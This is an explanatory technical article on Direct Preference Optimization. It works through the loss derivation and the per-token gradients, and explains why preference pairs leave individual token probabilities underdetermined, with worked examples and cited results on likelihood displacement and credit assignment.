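# Does Direct Preference Optimization control how individual token probabilities change?

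## What does Direct Preference Optimization train a model to do?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one better than the other. Training increases the better response's probability relative to the worse one's, with a frozen earlier copy of the model as the baseline. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was then the usual way to learn from comparisons. In RLHF, developers first trained a reward model to score responses, then had the language model generate responses and learn from their scores. DPO needs neither the separate reward model nor the generation step. It trains on a fixed dataset with a single loss function, a number that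 training reduces. On sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the RLHF methods they compared it with.

### How a model assigns probability to a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit $z$ and divides by the total:

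$$\pi(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Every logit appears in the softmax denominator, so no token's probability can change on its own. If one logit rises and the rest stay the same, that token's probability rises and every other token's probability falls. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the next position.

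The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability is −0.11 − 0.69 − 1.61, or about −2.41. Most of that total comes from the least likely token.

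Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually precedes DPO, works directly on this sum by training the model to raise the log-probabilities of example responses that the developer has collected. *Select and Improve* (2026) notes that this is the same as minimising the standard token-level cross-entropy loss. At each position, the model learns to give more probability to the token in the example. SFT trains only on examples of what to write, with none of what to avoid.

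### Learning from comparisons

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (the "loser"). In the original set-up, the SFT model wrote both responses and people chose between them. Developers now often build pairs without human labels. For the Olmo 3 family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) describe taking preferred responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model usually writes the better answer. Either way, the label applies to the whole response and doesn't mark the token at which the rejected answer went wrong.

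To turn such labels into a training signal, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$\Pr[\,y_w \text{ is preferred}\,] = \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad \text{where } a = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

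When the gap between the two rewards is zero, both responses are equally likely to be preferred, and when it is 2, the higher-scoring response is preferred about 88% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation below relies on this.

RLHF estimates the reward from the comparisons and then looks for a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

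$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the model being trained. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. Staying close to it matters because the reward estimate is reliable only for responses like those it was fitted on, and because a model trained only to maximize reward can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

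The setting β controls how strongly training penalizes departures from the reference model, so a smaller β permits larger departures. Performance is sensitive to this setting. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β for two models with 7 billion parameters and measured how well they followed instructions. The best values were 0.01 for one and 0.02 for the other, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for the same models. At 0.005, one model got worse and the other degenerated.

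### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. Write the KL term out as an average and gather everything under one logarithm, and the objective becomes

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference model with every response reweighted according to its reward. When $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of reward multiplies a response's weight by $e$, or about 2.7.

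The normalising constant $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to enumerate, so computing $\pi^*$ directly is impractical.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Instead of computing the best model from a reward, they solved for the reward that would make a given model the best one:

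$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward constant is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ (θ stands for its parameters), in the place of $\pi^*$, and ask for the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable. The result is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs in the dataset:

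$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Each of the two terms in $m$ is the implicit reward of a response, which is β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model. Their difference, $m$, is the margin. When training starts from the reference model, every margin is initially zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. A margin of 2 lowers the loss to about 0.13.

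Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, so is its implicit reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the margin in this form:

$$m = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}$$

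Each term in the sum is a token log-ratio. It is positive if the token has become more probable at its position than under the reference model, and negative if it has become less probable. Writing the loss in terms of tokens doesn't change it, but shows that the margin is a single total of gains and losses across perhaps hundreds of positions.

Developers of open models still use DPO, often in a variant that divides each sum by the length of its response. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 this way, with β at 5 and 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, between SFT and a final stage of reinforcement learning. That order follows Tülu 3, Ai2's 2024 recipe. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, the page for a 2026 model, lists a DPO version as the last stage of the Instruct line. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe Swiss-led open models that were trained with DPO after reinforcement learning.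 The larger model trained on 245,898 fixed pairs and then on fresh pairs of its own responses, and its average benchmark score rose from 55.3% to 61.2%. The smaller model trained only on fresh pairs, and its average rose from 49.3% to 54.8%. The best-funded laboratories seem to have moved away from DPO. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation between two researchers who worked on Olmo 3, Timbers says that DPO began to disappear from leading recipes around the time of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, as preferences moved into the reward used for reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, the host, guesses that DPO mainly fixes small flaws left by SFT on other models' outputs, and that laboratories with more refined pipelines have fewer of these flaws. He still expects DPO to work for teams building a recipe from scratch.

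### What one training step does to the tokens

Training lowers the loss in small steps, each of which moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For one pair the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[ \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}) \right]$$

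Inside the bracket, the sum over $y_w$ is the gradient that SFT on the preferred response would use. The sum over $y_l$ is the SFT gradient for the rejected response, with the opposite sign. The reference model's parameters never change, so it doesn't appear in the bracket and affects only the weight in front, through the margin.

That weight, $\sigma(-m)$, is a single number for the whole pair. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero, rises towards 1 as the rejected response's implicit reward exceeds the preferred response's by more, and falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

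Within a pair, every token's term has a coefficient of the same size, positive in the preferred response and negative in the rejected one. A comma therefore gets as much weight as a digit that makes a sum wrong. Dividing by length, as in Olmo 3, makes the coefficient's size β divided by the number of tokens in the response. With β at 5, that is 0.1 per token in a 50-token response and 0.01 per token in a 500-token one, but it is still equal for all tokens in the same response.

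Equal coefficients change token probabilities by different amounts, partly because of the softmax. If a token has probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$. The upward push on a preferred token's logit is therefore only 0.01 if the token already has probability 0.99, but 0.9 if it has probability 0.1. If training could adjust the logits at each position freely, the same small step would raise the log-probability of the unlikely token thousands of times more than that of the near-certain one, because the increase grows with the square of the push. For rejected tokens the signs reverse, so the downward push is strongest on tokens that already have low probability.

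Real models cannot adjust each position freely, either, because all positions share the same parameters. A step that raises one token's probability in one context also moves logits in other contexts, including those of the other response. Where both responses open with the same words, the token terms are identical in the two sums and cancel, so those words contribute no gradient. The same word can also occur in both responses after they diverge, but its contexts then differ, so the upward and downward pushes may only partly offset each other. Each term in the gradient on its own raises a preferred token or lowers a rejected one, but the combined step need not do either for any particular token. A small enough step on a single pair does reliably widen that pair's margin.

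But a margin is a difference between two sums, while a model writes one token at a time, from a distribution over its whole vocabulary at every position. Many different changes to token probabilities produce the same margin, including some that make the preferred response less probable, which researchers call likelihood displacement. If DPO trains only the difference, what determines how each token's probability changes?

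## Which probability changes does the loss fix, and which does it leave open?

For any one pair, the DPO loss depends only on the margin, $m = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$, where $\Delta_w$ is the change in the preferred response's log-probability relative to the reference model and $\Delta_l$ is the change in the rejected response's. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.5 means $\Delta_w - \Delta_l = 5$. The loss is the same whether the preferred response's log-probability rose by 5 while the rejected response's did not change, or the two fell by 20 and 25 respectively.

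The loss leaves three things open. First, the log-probabilities of the two responses can rise or fall together as long as the gap between them stays the same. Second, each response's change can be divided among its tokens in different ways, because $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are sums of token log-ratios and the loss depends only on these sums. Third, any probability the pair loses can move to different responses, because the loss has no term for responses outside the pair.

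### Four models with the same loss

Suppose the preferred response is (a, b, c) and the rejected one is (a, d, e). Under the reference model, token a has probability 0.5. After a, tokens b and d each have probability 0.4, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.2. Token c has probability 0.5 after (a, b), and token e has probability 0.5 after (a, d). Each response therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

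The table shows four trained models that each make the preferred response four times as probable as the rejected one. Probabilities not listed in the second column keep their reference values.

| Model | Changed token probabilities | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| (i) | b 0.6, d 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0375 | 0.8125 |
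| (ii) | c 0.8, e 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| (iii) | b 0.2, d 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.9375 |
| (iv) | a 0.01, b 0.6, d 0.15 | 0.003 | 0.00075 | 0.99625 |

With β at 0.1, all four cases have a margin of 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.139, and a loss of 0.626, down from 0.693 at the start. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ on the next gradient step is also the same, at about 0.47. A training log of losses and margins would therefore be identical for all four models.

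Models (i) and (ii) both appear successful, but they generate text differently. After a, model (i) picks b four times as often as d, while model (ii) still picks them equally often and makes its correction one token later. This difference affects responses outside the compared pair, such as those that begin with (a, b) and continue with something other than c. Their total probability is 0.1 under the reference model, 0.15 under model (i) and 0.04 under model (ii). Model (i)'s change is better if b is a good choice whatever follows, and model (ii)'s is better if b is good only when c follows. The preference pair provides no evidence about which of these is true.

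In model (iii), the preferred response is half as probable as it was, but the margin has grown because the rejected response has fallen to an eighth of its old probability. The two responses can rise together only so far, because probabilities sum to one. If the preferred response is four times as probable as the rejected one, its probability can be at most 0.8. Both probabilities can fall arbitrarily close to zero while keeping that ratio.

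Tokens other than b and d now have 0.75 of the probability after a, up from 0.2. The loss is the same however that probability is divided among them. They might begin an answer better than both responses in the pair, or nonsense. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) construct a case with only three possible responses in which the DPO loss falls while the model comes to produce mostly the third, which is worse and never appears in the data.

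Model (iv) is the same as model (i) except that a, the token both responses share, has collapsed from 0.5 to 0.01. To see why this costs nothing, write the two responses as $y_w = (s, u)$ and $y_l = (s, v)$, where $s$ is the shared opening. Each log-probability splits into a part for the opening and a part for the rest:

$$\log \pi(y_w \mid x) = \log \pi(s \mid x) + \log \pi(u \mid x, s), \qquad \log \pi(y_l \mid x) = \log \pi(s \mid x) + \log \pi(v \mid x, s)$$

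Subtraction removes $\log \pi(s \mid x)$, for the trained model and the reference model alike, and leaves

$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(u \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u \mid x, s)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, s)} \right]$$

The cancellation is exact at every setting of the parameters, so this pair would never lower a to 0.01. But a training step on another pair might, because both pairs update the same parameters, and nothing in this pair's loss would then raise a again. The preferred response would stay below 0.01 whatever happened to b and c, because a response can't be more probable than its own opening.

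The length-normalised variant used for Olmo 3 is an exception. It gives a shared token a coefficient of $\beta/|y_w|$ in one sum and $\beta/|y_l|$ in the other, and these cancel only when the responses are equally long. With β at 5, a preferred response of 500 tokens and a rejected one of 50, each shared token has a net coefficient of 0.01 − 0.1 = −0.09 in the margin, so training lowers the probability of the shared opening. If the preferred response is shorter, training raises that probability.

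### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, put the argument in general form in the first version of their paper, from February 2025. They treat DPO as a classifier that predicts which of two responses is better. If the right answer is "the first, with probability $p$", the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left( \frac{p}{1-p} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

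The right side of the equation is known, but the left side has two unknown probabilities, and one equation can't determine both. In the paper's example, their ratio has to be 20, which is true of 0.004 and 0.0002 but also of 0.4 and 0.02. (The paper prints 0.001 instead of 0.004, which would give a ratio of 5.) The same group proposes limiting how far the pair's probability may move, which in effect adds a second equation.

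The exponent $1/\beta$ makes the required ratio very large. If the reference model rates two responses as equally probable and people prefer the first 90% of the time, then at β = 0.1 the ratio has to reach $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, which is a log-probability gap of about 22. If each response has 200 tokens, a model can satisfy the equation by spreading the gap evenly, at only 0.055 per token, or by putting all of it on a single token.

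Adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this "likelihood underdetermination" in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. Training can shift both log-probabilities a long way. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) ran DPO on Pythia-410M, a small open model, with Anthropic's public comparisons of assistant replies. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 on average and that of rejected responses by 26.35, so the gap widened by 14.45. If both log-probabilities were 18.9 higher, the loss would be the same, but the preferred responses' log-probability would have risen by 7 and the rejected responses' would have fallen by 7.45.

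A lower loss also doesn't mean that the preferred response has become more probable than the rejected one, because the margin measures change from the reference model. If the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as probable as the preferred one, a fourfold improvement still leaves it 25 times as probable, and at β = 0.1 the loss is again 0.626. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, describe the set of models that lower the loss but still favour the rejected response, and conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives when the reference model is bad enough. That conclusion seems too strong, because the RLHF optimum also multiplies the reference ratio by a factor that depends on the reward gap, so it too can leave the rejected response more probable, as they acknowledge. When the same rewards set $p$, the equation above gives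 the same ratio as the RLHF optimum.

They also worry that training gets trapped among such models, because the gradient weakens as the margin grows. How much this matters depends on β. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 whichever response the reference model favors, and however strongly. Suppose the reference model makes the preferred response 100 times less likely than the rejected one. By the time training has made them equally likely, the weight has dropped to 0.39 at β = 0.1, which should hardly trap training, but to 0.01 at β = 1.

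### Does the KL penalty set the level?

The KL-penalised objective behind DPO has exactly one optimum for any given reward. At that optimum, a response's log-probability changes by $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term shifts all responses to a prompt equally, so it cancels when the loss compares two of them. The KL penalty can't determine this shift from the compared pairs alone, because $Z(x)$ also depends on the rewards of responses that nobody compared.

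Model (iii) is the exact KL-penalised optimum for a reward of −0.069 on the preferred response, −0.208 on the rejected one, and 0.132 on responses that follow a with some token other than b or d (if those tokens gain probability in proportion). The first two rewards differ by 0.139, as the margin requires, and the unseen responses have a higher reward than either response in the pair. Models (i), (ii) and (iv) are also exact optima, each for a different reward with the same gap of 0.139. Each reward has only one KL-penalised optimum, but several models remain possible because the pair doesn't determine the reward.

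The RLHF optimum can also lower the probability of a preferred response. The response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, a kind of average reward over what the reference model would write, weighted towards the best answers. A preferred response that was merely the better of two poor ones should lose probability, so a fall doesn't by itself prove an error. But RLHF samples other responses during training and estimates their rewards, while in DPO on a fixed dataset those rewards depend on how the network extrapolates.

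### The same loss from a weaker penalty

The revised version of the paper by Asadi and colleagues goes further and shows that the full KL penalty isn't needed to derive DPO at all. They replace it with a sum over $S_x$, the responses to prompt $x$ that appear in the dataset:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \sum_{y \in S_x} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

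Moving probability onto an unseen response now costs nothing, so all the probability that goes to unseen responses should go to the best of them. Call its reward $M$. At the optimum, shifting a little probability between that response and one in the dataset brings no benefit, and setting the two marginal values equal gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y) - M}{\beta} - 1 \qquad \text{for } y \in S_x$$

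Subtracting this equation for the rejected response from the one for the preferred response cancels both $M$ and the −1. This leaves the usual relation between the reward gap and the margin, and therefore the usual DPO loss.

The level is very different, though. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as $r(x,y)$, the right-hand side is −1 or less, and the optimum cuts the probability of $y$, whether preferred or rejected, to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference value. The condition is easy to meet, since a dataset usually holds two responses to a prompt and some other possible response is almost certainly as good. The $1/e$ arises because a response whose probability changes by a factor $t$ adds $t \log t$ times its reference probability to the penalty. This term is negative for $t$ below 1 and lowest at $t = 1/e$. In the full KL divergence, the removed probability has to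 go to other responses, and the penalty added there outweighs the reduction.

In the earlier example, suppose that the preferred response has the same reward as the best unseen response. The optimum then gives the preferred response a probability of 0.037, the rejected response 0.009, and the best unseen response the remaining 0.954. The loss is again 0.626.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) generalises the result to penalties of the form $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, of which KL is the case $f(t) = t \log t$. Each suitable $f$ has a DPO-like loss, with the derivative $f'$ in place of the logarithm, and each such loss also follows from a penalty on dataset responses only. If $f$ has its unique minimum at some $c$ between 0 and 1, and the best unseen response has at least as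 high a reward as any in the dataset, the optimum reduces every dataset response to at most $c$ times its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues therefore recommend functions with a minimum at 1 or above, and base their SquaredPO loss on such a function. At $c = 1$ the bound no longer forces a decrease, but it still allows the preferred response's probability to fall, and they describe their condition as necessary rather than sufficient.

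These results don't establish why preferred responses lose probability in practice. Training follows the gradient of the loss from a particular starting point, and it takes the same steps whichever problem the loss was derived from. Pipano and colleagues point out that two problems with the same loss can have very different optima, and they list training dynamics among the things their theory leaves out. The dataset-only optimum also puts all the remaining probability on the best unseen response, but nothing in the loss identifies that response. So the results show that a large fall in probability is compatible with the loss, as does the table above. Similarly, the original derivation doesn't prove that training on a few pairs reaches the RLHF optimum.

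There is also direct evidence that β restrains the model on responses outside the dataset. Asadi and colleagues trained the open model Zephyr-7B with DPO on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, using several values of β. They sampled 32 responses per test prompt from each trained model to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model, and found that larger β gave smaller divergence. A plausible reason is that a larger β makes the gradient weight fall sooner. The weight reaches 0.12 at a log-probability gap of 20 when β is 0.1, but only at a gap of 200 when β is 0.01. This limits how far the model moves from the reference, but does not determine the direction of the change.

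### What more comparisons would settle

With enough comparisons, the freedom disappears. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, consider a prompt with $K$ possible responses and a sampling process that gives every pair some chance of comparison. In that setting they show that the DPO loss can't have two different optima. Write $\theta_i$ for the implicit reward of response $i$ and $\mu_i$ for its sampling probability. The curvature of the loss in any direction $v$ is

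$$\sum_{i<j} \mu_i \mu_j \, \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big(1 - \sigma(\theta_i - \theta_j)\big)(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This is positive unless all the $v_i$ are equal, so the only change that leaves the loss flat is adding the same constant to every implicit reward. The model can't do that, because it would multiply every response's probability by the same factor and the probabilities would no longer sum to one. With a single pair, the model can lower the probabilities of both responses together because the lost probability can go to unseen responses, but there are none when the comparisons cover every response.

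Once the probability of every response is fixed, so is the probability of every token in every context. For example, the probability of b after a is the total probability of all responses that begin with (a, b), divided by the total for all those that begin with a. Models (i) and (ii) would no longer tie, because they would differ on comparisons involving responses that start with (a, b) and don't continue with c.

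The result doesn't require comparing every pair. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, describe the general condition for the Bradley-Terry model, a condition that goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957. A unique finite set of scores exists exactly when, however one divides the possible responses into two groups, some response in the first group has beaten some response in the second. If the responses fall into separate clusters with no comparisons between them, no amount of data within the clusters can determine how one cluster ranks against another.

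A typical preference dataset is close to the worst case. With one pair per prompt, the comparison links two responses and leaves every other response unconnected. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ responses of 100 tokens, while Olmo 3 used at most 260,000 pairs across all its prompts. DPO therefore leaves probability changes open because the pairs are sparse, and the same loss function would leave none open if the comparisons linked all the responses.

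Guo and colleagues reach the same conclusion by decomposing the loss. They show that, with unlimited comparisons, the DPO loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to how often it beats the others. The second is a regulariser that uses no preference labels and penalises differences in implicit reward between any two responses. If the regulariser covers all possible responses, it is zero only when the model equals the reference model.

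They then estimate the first term from a limited dataset but keep the second, the regulariser, over all responses. At any optimum, the ratio of trained to reference probability has the same value $C$ for every unseen response. The ratio is above $C$ for responses that win more than they lose and below $C$ for those that lose more than they win. With a single pair, the preferred response has the highest ratio. Since the average of the ratios, weighted by the reference probabilities, must be 1, the preferred response's ratio is above 1 and its probability has to rise. If the regulariser is also estimated from the labelled pairs alone, the sum becomes the ordinary DPO loss again, which doesn't fix the common level of the ratios.

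A unique optimum can still be the wrong one. Chen and colleagues also prove that the optimum depends on how often each response is compared, unless people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Real preferences are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and then the sampling scheme affects the result even with infinite data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) finds a similar dependence when the language model can't represent every possible set of response probabilities.

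### Why one-sided labels have no finite optimum

DPO may have no optimum even with full coverage. The curvature argument of Chen and colleagues rules out more than one optimum but doesn't guarantee that one exists. For example, the function $e^{-x}$ curves upwards everywhere but has no lowest point.

Preference datasets usually record one verdict per pair, so the preferred response has won 100% of the recorded comparisons. This makes $p = 1$ and the ratio $p/(1-p)$ in the earlier equation infinite. The loss on such a pair is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at 10, and it keeps falling as the margin grows without ever reaching zero. If ten verdicts split nine to one, the best margin would be log 9, or about 2.2. In terms of Ford's condition, the rejected response has no wins, so it needs a score of minus infinity.

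Building on an argument by Azar and colleagues, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) show how this affects the set of optimal solutions in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each response's probability separately. At every global minimum, the preferred response is then infinitely more probable than the rejected one, relative to the reference model, for any β above zero. This requires only that the rejected responses have probability zero and the preferred ones have a probability above zero, however small. A model that gives the preferred response a probability of one in a billion and the rejected response zero has a lower loss than model (i), yet nearly everything it writes may be absent from the training data. β affects how fast training moves towards such a solution,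 but not which solutions are optimal.

Fisch and colleagues think this idealisation is more realistic than it looks, because a model may have billions of parameters and only one or two labels per pair. But a neural network can't adjust each response separately, so its shared parameters determine much of what the loss leaves open, and the result isn't necessarily good. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a restricted set of possible models and a small β. When two particular responses happen to be missing from the data, DPO extrapolates a wrong reward to responses it has no data on, and the preferred responses in the dataset end up less probable than under the reference model.

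In practice, developers stop training long before any margin becomes infinite. Asadi and colleagues note that with early stopping, their single equation applies to one-sided labels too, with the finite ratio the model has reached replacing the target. The two probabilities in that ratio, and the token probabilities that make them up, depend on where training started, how the network links one context to another, and when training stopped.

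## Can DPO still learn which tokens matter?

DPO trains one network on many thousands of pairs, so the network may learn which tokens make a response better even though no single pair identifies them. If it does, the lack of a token-level target may do little harm. Rafailov and colleagues make the strongest case for this in *From r to Q*. They show that a DPO model defines a reward for every token and argue that the model can learn these rewards from labels on whole responses.

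### Writing as a series of decisions

The argument treats each token $a$ as a decision that the model makes in a context $s$, the prompt and the text so far. Each choice earns a reward $r(s,a)$, possibly zero, and a response's total reward is the sum. How good a choice is depends on what the token earns at once and on what can follow it. The value $V^*(s)$ summarises the reward still to come:

$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\,(r(s,a) + V^*(s'))/\beta}$$

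Here $s'$ is the context after adding $a$, and a finished response has a value of zero. At the start of a response the value equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, and later it is the same kind of weighted average over possible continuations.

For the model $\pi^*$ that best trades reward against the KL penalty, each token log-ratio satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

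So a token gains probability when its own reward plus the value after it exceeds the value before it.

Suppose a response is about to name the capital of Australia, and the reference model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it is given only at the final full stop. With β = 1, the value before the name is log(0.5e + 0.5), or 0.62. It becomes 1 after "Canberra" and 0 after "Sydney", so the log-ratios of the two names are 0.38 and −0.62. If nothing written later affects the reward, every later token, including the full stop, has a log-ratio of zero, so the optimal model puts all the credit on the city name.

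Adding up the log-ratios over a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The $\beta \log Z(x)$ term drops out of the comparison as before, which gives the ordinary DPO loss. If training reached the optimum for the true reward, labels on whole responses would be enough to credit the right tokens.

### What the theorem guarantees

Many different token rewards lead to the same optimal model. In the example above, giving the reward of 1 at "Canberra" instead of at the full stop doesn't change the optimal model. More generally, potential shaping adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to every token's reward, and this leaves the optimal model unchanged for any function $\Phi$ of the context that is zero for finished responses. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only in this way, and prove that DPO's log-ratios can represent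 at least one reward from every class of equivalent rewards.

For text, these classes are very large. A context can arise only by writing exactly those tokens in that order, so if two token rewards give every response the same total, $\Phi$ can be the running difference between them, which makes them equivalent. The theorem therefore means that token probabilities can represent any reward on whole responses. This answers the worry that DPO's form might exclude some useful token rewards, but it doesn't establish which reward training will find. Every model is optimal for some token reward, including all four models with the same loss in the earlier table. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determines how close the learned credit comes to the true credit.

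How much can be learned about reward from comparisons is a separate question. For decision problems with finitely many states, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons of whole sequences determine the reward of every reachable step up to potential shaping. Comparing fragments as well, down to single steps, would remove the remaining ambiguity. Both results require infinite data and people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

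Even unlimited comparisons of whole sequences leave more than one equivalent reward possible, but this doesn't harm DPO because equivalent rewards have the same optimal model. This is consistent with the earlier result that enough comparisons determine every token's probability. Neither result applies when there is only one pair per prompt, so whether DPO credits the right tokens in that case has to be tested by experiment.

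### The altered summaries

Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs that DPO assigns credit to individual tokens in Pythia 2.8B, an open model that they trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 at an interview and then received an offer of $38,000. The researchers took a correct summary of the post and introduced two errors, changing the offer to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. They then computed the implicit reward of each token in both versions.

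The wrong salary and the wrong job stood out, while the other tokens kept similar rewards. The second error stood out even though it came after the first, so the first hadn't lowered the rewards of every token that followed. The same pattern appeared in two other examples, an invented "busted knee" in a post about running and an "iPhone" in a post about cameras. The researchers describe the evidence as qualitative and call for a large-scale study.

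The model might instead mark these errors only because it has learned to avoid improbable tokens. A salary of $250,000 is improbable after that post, and DPO pushes hardest against rejected tokens that already have low probability. A better test would compare each error with an equally improbable but correct phrase.

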